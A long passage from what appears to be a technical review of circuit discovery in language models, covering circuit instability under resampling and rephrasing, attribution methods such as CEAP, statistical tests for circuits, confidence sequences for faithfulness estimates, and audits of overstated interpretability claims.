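GPT-2's perfect scores on verb agreement mean little, because its circuit for that task has a single connection. The average for paraphrases covers only five rows, where the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the bootstrap looks even worse by comparison.

Resampling the same data changes a circuit more than new data does, which is odd. The paper suggests that sampling noise affects individual connections while the general mechanism survives a change of prompts, but new datasets contain sampling noise too. Although a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the original examples and repeats others, the averages from two bootstrap samples of size *n* differ by about as much as those from two new samples of the same size. In both cases the variance of the difference is roughly 2σ²/*n*, where σ is the standard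 deviation of the scores.

The gap therefore probably comes from some other difference between the datasets, possibly their size, which the paper doesn't report. If the new datasets were four times as large, their averages would vary half as much. Paraphrases may also reuse the names and years of the original prompts, which would make the samples more alike.

The circuits' errors also suggest that the datasets differed. For indirect object identification in the ordinary Llama, circuits from bootstrap samples disagreed with the full model on 66% of examples, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The circuit from the original dataset, without any resampling, had an error of 65%, so the bootstrap didn't cause the high error. The paper takes errors like these as a sign that circuits don't generalise well to small changes in the data, but much of the instability in this case may be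 that of a circuit that never worked well.

The paper tentatively proposes calling a circuit stable only if its mean index over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. Only GPT-2's one-connection circuit meets this threshold. The threshold is much stricter for small circuits than for large ones. Llama's circuit for indirect objects had seven connections, so replacing one lowers the index to 6/8, or 0.75.

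### Different settings on the same data

Changing the settings could alter a circuit even more. The paper compared seven combinations of attribution method, averaging rule and ablation in the instruction-tuned Llama. On the later-year task, a circuit with 10 connections shared only three with the reference circuit of 28, for an index of 0.086. Circuits of those sizes could have scored at most 0.36. Yet the two were about equally faithful, with errors of 0.20 and 0.19. On the indirect-object task, circuits with nine and six connections shared only one, for an index of 0.071.

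Some connections recur across analysis settings. When the paper varied several settings at once for the later-year task in GPT-2, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections. Seven of these appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, while about half appeared in fewer than 10%. These frequencies show whether a connection is selected consistently, much as the bootstrap filter from the 2025 shared task tests whether its sign is stable.

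### Three kinds of variance

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that three kinds of instability need different responses. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when the examples change but the wording stays the same. Rephrasing variance is the change in a circuit when the wording changes. Sample-wise variance is the spread of one circuit's faithfulness across individual examples.

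To reduce resampling variance, they introduce conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). Both CEAP and the refined version of attribution patching move the input from the counterfactual to the base in *K* small steps. The refined version averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies it by the total change in a value *a*, while CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in that step:

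$$I_{\text{refined}}=(a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_k,\qquad I_{\text{CEAP}}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_k(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Here *m* is the output measure. Suppose *a* rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The true effect of *a* is 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. The refined version gives 5/3 × 2/3, or about 1.11, because it also counts the large middle change, which had no effect. If another branch has a true effect and a score of 1, the refined version wrongly ranks *a* above it.

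Wu and colleagues prove that conductance avoids this error when the output is a sum of separate branches. In that case, one branch gets a larger absolute score than another exactly when patching it alone has a larger effect. The refined version has no such guarantee. The theorem doesn't cover branches that interact or the effect of removing many connections at once. It also doesn't cover sampling, so only experiments can show whether CEAP makes circuits more stable.

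For those experiments, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 examples each from about 10,000, which gave six pairs of circuits at each size. They used the same three tasks, with two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's overlaps were about equal to or higher than the refined version's. The paper shows these results only in graphs and gives no summary number for the gain. CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful.

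A better score can't remove the variance caused by rephrasing if the model processes different wordings differently. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each sentence in a verb agreement task on GPT-2 small, and the sentence patterns fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and almost not at all between groups. The overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases is between circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between wordings, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with this result.

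In one test, Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent", which needs a singular verb. The model then preferred plural verbs by 0.22 in probability, whereas the full model prefers singular ones by 0.12. They describe this as pushing the model in the opposite direction. But a circuit that did nothing could give the same result, because everything outside the circuit keeps its values from "The teachers the parents", which needs a plural verb. The test still shows that the circuit failed to transfer, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to control the model.

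They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because the task can be worded in endless ways. Training models with mostly zero weights didn't help. In the closest comparison of a sparse and an ordinary model, the average overlap between wordings on one coding task was 0.31 for the sparse model and 0.37 for the ordinary one. On another coding task, it was 0.39 for both.

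Wu and colleagues consider the variation in faithfulness between sentences largely benign. One sentence's faithfulness was about 20 away from the ideal value of 1, even though they had searched for a circuit on that sentence alone. Such extreme values usually occurred because the model's own effect, which is the denominator of the score, was near zero. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller in these cases. They therefore recommend adding up the effects over all sentences before dividing. This reasoning applies to sentences where the model's own effect is weak, and does not justify dismissing a circuit's failures where the effect is strong.

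### Thousands of defensible analyses

Differences between circuits might not matter if researchers drew the same conclusion from all of them. Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The EU AI Act motivated the test. It requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and two competent analysts should file compatible accounts of the same system.

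Mahale fixed the plan in advance and combined published options for the discovery objective, ablation, counterfactual inputs, evaluation metric, cut-off, prompt and seed, which chose the prompts to sample. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about its main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the chance that two analyses give different claims:

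$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number of analyses that give claim *c* and *N* the total number. It was 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of the analyses, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28%. Using one evaluation metric throughout lowered the flip rate to 59.4%, while fixing the seed hardly changed it.

Most of this disagreement is between circuits of different sizes. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and only about a fifth of the pairs were of equal size. This makes the median overlap of 4% less concerning, since a circuit of 10 connections can't have an overlap index above 0.1% with one of 10,000. The two most common claims, which Mahale regards as contradictory, could both be true of the same network if its ten strongest connections were in late layers and most of the weaker ones were in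 early layers.

When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claim, 27.1% of pairs still differed in location. This is the study's best evidence that the choice of analysis affects the explanation. Among random circuits of equal size, 38.2% of pairs differed, so the discovered circuits contain information about the network.

### Different circuits with the same behaviour

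In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits with different connections can implement the same mechanism. In their task, the model had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" it should continue with D. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. Running ACDC on three samples per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

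Each circuit scored higher than all 100 random sets with the same number of connections. This test is easy to pass, because random connections may not form an unbroken path through the network. More convincingly, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
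|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a condition's connections appeared in all three of its circuits. Circuits were still about as accurate on another sample from the same condition as on their own sample. In all but the smallest model, using the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions, rather than only those shared by all five, recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy.

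However, the circuits weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common tokens, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since the circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

They also report that connections specific to one band helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own band. They say elsewhere that connections unique to one band add almost nothing, yet the gains in this test equal the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit. The test may therefore have included connections that several bands share, which would make the high percentages less surprising. This problem doesn't affect the accuracies in the table.

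Their interchange interventions are also weaker evidence. Copying the whole state between bands gave an IIA of at least 0.94 in the four larger models, but this was at layers near the end of the network, where the state may hold little except the answer.

As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised table, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six models used different groups of components for these two rules. In those models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked equally well on each other's data. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

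When the main comparison was repeated on subject–verb agreement, circuits were at most 1.9 points more accurate on their own frequency band than on the others, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the five models.

Mahale rejects this explanation of the conflicting claims because the circuits in that study behaved differently. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the two accuracies would produce by chance, was only 0.015. But accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.95 across circuit sizes. Circuits that are right about half the time may not work, so their low agreement is weak evidence about their mechanisms. Among the accurate circuits, the low kappa means they rarely fail on the same examples, which is some evidence against one shared mechanism. The kappa could also be low because different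 ablations disturb different sentences.

The two studies can both be right. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the tokens but kept the analysis fixed. Each circuit retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Mahale changed the analysis and included circuits that performed poorly.

### Connections, components or neurons

If individual connections are too unstable, researchers could compare whole attention heads and MLP blocks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether circuits made of these components are consistent across examples and specific to a task. Li and Subramani used six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of components, then defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. They repeated this with individual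 MLP neurons.

Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

| Unit and attribution method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Components, refined attribution patching | 88.6% | 0.7 |
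| Components, relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, refined attribution patching | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Relevance patching replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal designed to preserve the total attribution from layer to layer.

Component circuits were stable largely because the same components appeared for every task. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Removing a whole MLP block can damage many unrelated abilities, so high overlap between such circuits is weak evidence that a method has found how the model does a particular task. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific but varied greatly between examples. In Gemma-2, SAE features behaved much like neurons.

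The components in a circuit also depended more on the method than on the task. Circuits from the two attribution methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits from refined attribution patching for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Li and Subramani's results therefore give little reason to expect that using a coarser unit will make different methods agree.

Coarser units can also make a circuit look better than it is. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the core shared by all five conditions this way, its accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than with only the selected connections.

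### What unstable connections count against

Instability most weakens claims about particular connections. If a connection is missing from the circuit in half of the bootstrap samples, a researcher can't use one search to establish that it is part of the mechanism. And if two circuits work equally well but share few connections, neither can be called the only circuit for the task. Reporting how often each connection appears would be more informative than showing a single diagram, and a circuit made of the connections that appear in most runs is a better estimate. In the copying task, combining the three runs this way raised accuracy by about 5 points.

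A claim about what a group of components does can still hold after these changes. The known copying mechanism uses one kind of attention head to record which token came before and another to find the earlier match and copy what followed it. In the largest Pythia model, all 25 heads whose attention fitted the second role were in the core that every condition shared, although the connections around them varied.

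Function is therefore the better basis for deciding whether two circuits support the same explanation, provided that both work and the comparison goes beyond average accuracy. Testing each circuit on the other's data is a good start, but two different mechanisms can give the same answers. The network might also contain several routes that can each do the task. In the copying task, accuracy fell to near zero after a circuit was removed, which is evidence against wholly separate routes because a separate route should have kept working. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled whether the model has partly independent routes, and say that targeted ablation of several circuits would give more direct evidence.

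## Which tests turn a faithfulness score into a supported claim?

On its own, a high faithfulness score supports a narrower claim than "this is the circuit for the task", and a researcher has to work out what that claim is before testing it.

### The quantity behind a score

Statisticians call the quantity that a study tries to measure its estimand. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines one for interpretability experiments by averaging a score *Y*, which lies between 0 and 1, over a distribution of inputs *D* and a distribution of interventions Π:

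$$\theta=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;i\sim\Pi}\big[Y(x,i)\big]$$

IIA has this form, with *Y* = 1 when the network and the high-level causal model give the same output.

Changing the distribution of inputs or interventions changes the claim. For example, when everything outside a two-digit addition circuit has its counterfactual value, the circuit might give the right answer on 96% of sums without a carry and 60% of sums with one (these numbers are invented). About 45% of sums carry, so its accuracy over all sums would be 0.55 × 96% + 0.45 × 60% ≈ 80%. On a test set without carries, it would be 96%. If the researcher instead copies a counterfactual value into only one outside component at a time, accuracy over all sums might be 99%. All three figures describe the same circuit, but "99% faithful" would mislead anyone who expects it to add without help from the rest of the network.

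Asiaee found a larger difference in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A compression method merged the 512 units of one hidden layer into 256. Asiaee swapped some of the 256 values with those from another image, made the matching swap in the original network, and checked whether both networks predicted the same digit. They agreed 98.4% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. The choice of score can also matter. In a related test at a 50% chance of a swap, counting mismatched digits gave a fidelity of 0.67 and comparing probabilities gave 0.58, although the two scores were statistically indistinguishable at 20% or less.

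The direction of a patch is also part of the estimand. A researcher can copy a component's counterfactual value into a run on the base input and see what breaks, or copy its base value into a run on the counterfactual input and see what recovers. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two effects differ by an interaction term:

$$\mathrm{INT}=Y(b)-Y(b,M(c))-Y(c,M(b))+Y(c)$$

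Here *Y*(*b*) and *Y*(*c*) are the output measures on the base and counterfactual inputs, and *Y*(*b*, *M*(*c*)) is the measure on *b* when component *M* has its value from *c*. Suppose the output is 1 if *M* and one other component both have their base values, and 0 otherwise. Giving *M* its counterfactual value in the base run lowers the output from 1 to 0, but giving *M* alone its base value in the counterfactual run leaves the output at 0. The two experiments therefore suggest opposite conclusions about whether *M* matters.

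In GPT-2 small, the two directions ranked attention heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996) for subject–verb agreement, where the paired sentences differ by one word. For indirect object identification with different names in the counterfactual, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

### Three tests for a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three expectations about an ideal circuit into statistical tests. Each null hypothesis assumes that the circuit is ideal in some respect, so rejecting the null is evidence against the circuit.

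The equivalence test compares the circuit's performance with the full model's. If Δ is the circuit's task score on an input minus the model's, the null hypothesis is that each beats the other about equally often:

$$H_0:\;\left|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right|<\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.1, the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats the full model between 40% and 60% of the time. The researcher counts the circuit's wins and calculates the probability of a count at least this lopsided if the true rate were at the edge of that range. Rejection shows that one of the two reliably scores higher, but not by how much, so a circuit that trails by 0.001 logits on every input fails. Failing to reject may only reflect a small sample. A circuit that wins on 25% of inputs passes when tested on 20 inputs (p ≈ 0.13) but fails when tested on 100 (p ≈ 0.001). To establish equivalence, a test would need the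 opposite null hypothesis, that the two differ.

In the independence test, researchers ablate the circuit and test the null hypothesis that the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores on the same inputs. They measure the dependence between the two lists of scores with a statistic that also detects non-linear relationships, then shuffle one list many times to see how often chance produces a stronger dependence.

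Rejecting independence shows that the rest of the network still carries information related to the model's performance. It doesn't show that the rest can do the task, because an unusual name could lower both scores. A pass doesn't show that the rest can't do the task either, because if it gave the right answer by the same margin every time, its scores would be constant and therefore independent of the model's.

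The minimality test looks for superfluous connections. Let δ(*e*) be the average absolute change in the circuit's score when the researcher removes connection *e*. For comparison, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections *e*′, and recorded δ(*e*′). They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. The null hypothesis for each connection is

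$$H_0:\;P\big(\delta(e)>\delta(e')\big)>0.9$$

The test used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of connections tested. Rejecting the null hypothesis for even one connection shows that this connection matters more than a randomly added one less than 90% of the time. A pass means only that no single connection looks unnecessary.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two compiled programs and to four circuits that other researchers had found in trained networks:

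| Circuit | Network | Equivalence (share of inputs where the circuit beats the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that are x | compiled | pass (identical outputs) | pass (1.00) | pass |
| Reversing a sequence | compiled | pass (identical outputs) | pass (1.00) | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | two-layer transformer | fail (3%) | pass (0.67) | pass |
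| Variable name in a Python docstring | four-layer transformer | fail (10%) | fail (0.01) | unclear |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | fail (24%) | fail (0.01) | fail |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | fail (7%) | fail (<0.001) | fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because the paper's main text reports a pass but its appendix reports a failure, with fewer than half of the connections distinguishable from random additions.

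Both GPT-2 circuits failed every test, but they were far from arbitrary, since each was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. They were also larger than necessary, as Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the later-year circuit and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

### What later work made of the tests

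The compiled programs show that the tests accept a clean circuit, but these programs are easy cases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of them and found essentially no interaction between a component and the rest of the network in 99. Success on such programs is therefore little evidence of how the tests behave when components depend on each other.

Interactions also affect knockouts. Shi and colleagues found that, for both GPT-2 tasks, giving the whole model counterfactual values did less damage than giving them to the circuit alone. On the indirect-object task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing all 144 attention heads lowered the preference for the right name by 3.68 logits, while replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 4.7. The damage from removing a circuit therefore doesn't measure how much of the task the circuit performs.

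Testing connections one at a time can miss groups that could be removed together. Suppose two connections add 3 and −3 to the preference for the right answer. Removing either one changes the output, so both appear necessary, but removing both changes nothing. For this reason, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats a circuit that any single removal would break as minimal in only one of several senses, and not the strictest. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested every subset of connections in 19 small circuits and found that one with 12 connections needed only 3. Testing every subset is practical only for small circuits, since 12 connections have 4,096 subsets and 100 have more than 10<sup>30</sup>.

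Removing a discovered circuit's connections and running the search again on what is left checks for a backup more directly than the independence test does. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models, and the second search found almost nothing faithful in any of them. This is good evidence against a compact backup circuit, although the paper notes that the search could have missed a much larger one or one that needs a different search objective.

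### Looking at results while sampling

Once the estimand is clear, the next problem is how many interventions it takes to estimate it. If the researcher fixes the number *n* in advance and the scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ when

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{\ln 40}{2\times 0.05^2}\approx 737.8$$

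A sample of 738 interventions gives a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of 0.05. This interval is conservative because it holds for any distribution of scores. For an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) near 0.95, the usual normal approximation gives a half-width of about 0.016 with the same sample.

The guarantee holds only if the interval is checked once, after all 738 interventions. Researchers often watch the score as results come in and stop when it looks convincing. An ordinary 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time at any one check, but over ten evenly spaced checks the chance of at least one miss is about 19%. With unlimited checks, a miss becomes certain. A researcher who stops at the first favourable interval is likely to stop on one of these misses.

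A confidence sequence repairs this. It is a series of intervals *C*<sub>n</sub>, one for each sample size, with a joint guarantee:

$$P(\theta\in C_n\text{ for all }n)\ge 1-\delta$$

The researcher can then stop at any time for any reason. The simplest construction divides the 5% error, δ, among all possible sample sizes, assigning δ<sub>n</sub> = 6δ/(π²*n*²) to size *n*, and puts δ<sub>n</sub> into Hoeffding's formula. The resulting interval is wide, with a half-width of 0.109 at 738 interventions, and narrowing the half-width to 0.05 takes 4,172 interventions.

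A second construction adapts to how much the scores actually vary. It treats each candidate value *m* of the true mean as a betting game:

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)\big)$$

The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and chooses each stake λ<sub>t</sub> using only earlier results. If *m* is the true mean, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the sequence excludes *m* once the capital bet against it reaches 20. Asiaee caps the stake at ½, so each success multiplies the capital against *m* = 0.90 by up to 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. At that maximum rate, the capital passes 20 after 62 successes in a row. When Asiaee compared the digit network with an exact copy of itself, the betting sequence needed 64 tests to establish a fidelity of at least 0.90, and the Hoeffding sequence 889.

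The table shows how many interventions other claims required. The digit-network results use a 10% chance of a swap. The GPT-2 score is the share of the model's preference for the right name that returns when the researcher restores a set of attention heads.

| Claim | Hoeffding sequence | Betting sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Merged digit network, fidelity ≥ 0.90 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Merged digit network, fidelity ≥ 0.95 | 9,849 | 342 |
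| Digit network without its least variable units, fidelity ≥ 0.90 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Digit network without its least variable units, fidelity ≥ 0.95 | 6,888 | 252 |
| 13 heads in GPT-2 small, recovery ≥ 0.90 | 1,875 | 102 |
| 13 heads in GPT-2 small, recovery ≥ 0.95 | more than 2,000 | 357 |

Asiaee summarises the reduction in sample size as 10 to 30 times, relative to a very loose bound. A researcher who had planned a fixed sample could rule out a success rate below 0.90 with 29 successes in a row, since 0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 0.047. Being free to keep looking therefore requires only roughly twice as many samples in this case. The guarantee also held up in simulation. The 95% betting sequence contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 evaluations, with a look after every ten samples.

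Tighter bounds can also settle comparisons. With a 50% chance of a swap, the merged network disagreed with the original 3.3 percentage points less often than a randomly pruned one did. The margin of error was 6.7 points with the Hoeffding sequence and 1.6 with the betting sequence, so only the betting sequence supports a difference between the two networks.

Some researchers also steer their sampling towards interventions that seem likely to fail. They then sample from a distribution *q* instead of Π, so Asiaee weights each score by Π(*i*)/*q*(*i*) to keep the estimand the same. However, confirming a high score takes more interventions. In one borderline case, the median number needed was 1,217 with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with a sampler that learned from earlier failures.

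### Choosing the best layer

A claim about where a network stores something usually follows a search over layers, and the best layer's measured score tends to exceed its true score. Suppose 12 layers all have a true interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.80 and independent errors. The highest measured IIA will average about 1.63 standard errors above 0.80, which is 0.89 with 50 test pairs and 0.82 with 1,000. In practice, layers are tested on the same pairs, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is usually smaller.

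The inflation from choosing a layer on test data varies a lot. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probes models of electrical brain activity. Over its 36 comparisons, choosing the layer on test data rather than separate validation data raised the peak score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine of them, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output, but scored more than 0.01 below it when the layer was chosen on validation data. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which chose among 12 layers, the average inflation for each task was only 0.001 to 0.019.

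A search over attention heads has many more candidates. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, searched Mistral-7B for heads where the distances between demographic groups match the differences in those groups' survey answers. To measure how high the best correlation could be by chance, Robbani repeatedly shuffled the group labels and recorded the highest correlation among all 1,024 heads each time. The 95th percentile of these maxima was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the kind of group. In this max-statistic test, the p-value is the share of shuffles whose highest correlation equals or exceeds the highest correlation with the real labels.

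The highest correlation among the heads passed the shuffle test for all six kinds of group, but it still overstated the strength of the match. For groups defined by age and party, the best head's correlation was 0.74, but it fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 when Robbani chose the head on some of the data and scored it on the rest. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. The held-out correlation is the better measure of strength, because the shuffle test only checks whether the best head beats chance.

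Correcting for multiple comparisons takes fewer extra interventions than one might expect. With Bonferroni, a confidence interval with a half-width of 0.05 requires 1,431 interventions per layer for 32 layers and 2,125 per head for 1,024 heads, compared with 738 for a single site. Researchers have to count every candidate they tried, so testing five methods at 32 layers makes 160 candidates.

Researchers who want a list of findings rather than one winner often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they call significant. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for 160 tests of how their circuits functioned, and 38 remained significant. Without a correction, 160 tests of effects that don't exist would produce about eight false positives at a 5% significance threshold.

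### Audits of published claims

Two groups have tried to measure how far published claims go beyond their evidence. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers. It rated the evidence and wording of each claim on a three-step scale: association, the effect of an intervention, and counterfactual claims, including claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique. For 53.5% of the claims, a reader could take the wording to be stronger than the evidence. Resampling whole papers gave an interval of 44% to 63% for that share.

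Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, produced these labels under human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers led to corrections in 16% of them. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then labelled every claim again. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the evidence and 0.56 for the wording. The wording score was below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the wording of only 34% of the claims.

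The headline figure depends on the labelling at least as much as on the choice of papers. When Claude repeated the labelling with a fixed prompt, it found a gap in 41.9% of claims, which is outside the published interval. The figure also depends heavily on how a few verbs are classified. The labelling rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the paper's own checklist for authors lists it under association. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, because it measures how readers might interpret the wording of the claims.

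Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, searched ten deliberately chosen papers for the assumptions under which a causal claim follows from an experiment, such as that a patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. A single coder found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of the papers. Eight wholly or partly treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as if it established the cause.

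Two people then coded 30 papers. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a validation score for them. Either 19 or 26 papers made this substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Lin and Liu stress that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders couldn't have seen one because they read only titles, abstracts and basic details. The evidence on whether papers include such a section comes from the first ten papers.

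Reading the full text has limits too. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), an audit of five papers on evaluating SAEs, acknowledges that it can't detect a control that researchers ran but didn't report. Overstated claims are evidently common in this literature, but none of these audits gives a reliable percentage.

### A precise answer to the wrong question

A narrow interval around the wrong estimand arguably proves nothing about a mechanism. Asiaee largely agrees, saying that the method addresses estimation and can't establish that an explanation captures the causal structure of interest.

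In Asiaee's results, one pruning method kept 384 of the 512 hidden units and had a fidelity of 0.101, about what guessing among ten digits would give. Keeping 384 random units gave 0.988. The most likely explanation is a fault in how the pruning method was set up. Comparing the method with random selection reveals the problem, while running more interventions would only have measured the faulty result more precisely.

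In GPT-2, restoring three heads recovered 96.4% of the preference for the right name, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2%. This doesn't show that the other ten heads do almost nothing, because recovery measures only one direction of patching. The score also counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, so a circuit that overshoots gets the same score as one that recovers the preference exactly. A flexible featurizer can reach near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even in an untrained network, and a narrower confidence interval around that IIA wouldn't make it evidence that the network represents the variable.

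The interval is still useful despite this objection. Even a well-chosen estimand doesn't support a claim if its interval is wide, and a narrow interval can refute one. At a 50% chance of a swap, the intervals for all the compressed digit networks were entirely below 0.90. That rules out the claim that any of them is at least 90% faithful under strong interventions, whatever the ideal test would be. A high score is weaker evidence, because it only shows that the explanation held under the interventions in Π.

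Asiaee therefore recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, weak and strong. To claim that fidelity exceeds 0.90 under every one of them, a researcher can use an ordinary 95% bound for each distribution without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the claim is false, fidelity is 0.90 or lower under at least one distribution, and the bound for that distribution has at most a 5% chance of wrongly exceeding 0.90. If the researcher reports only the most favourable distribution, they need the correction and have to name that distribution in the claim.
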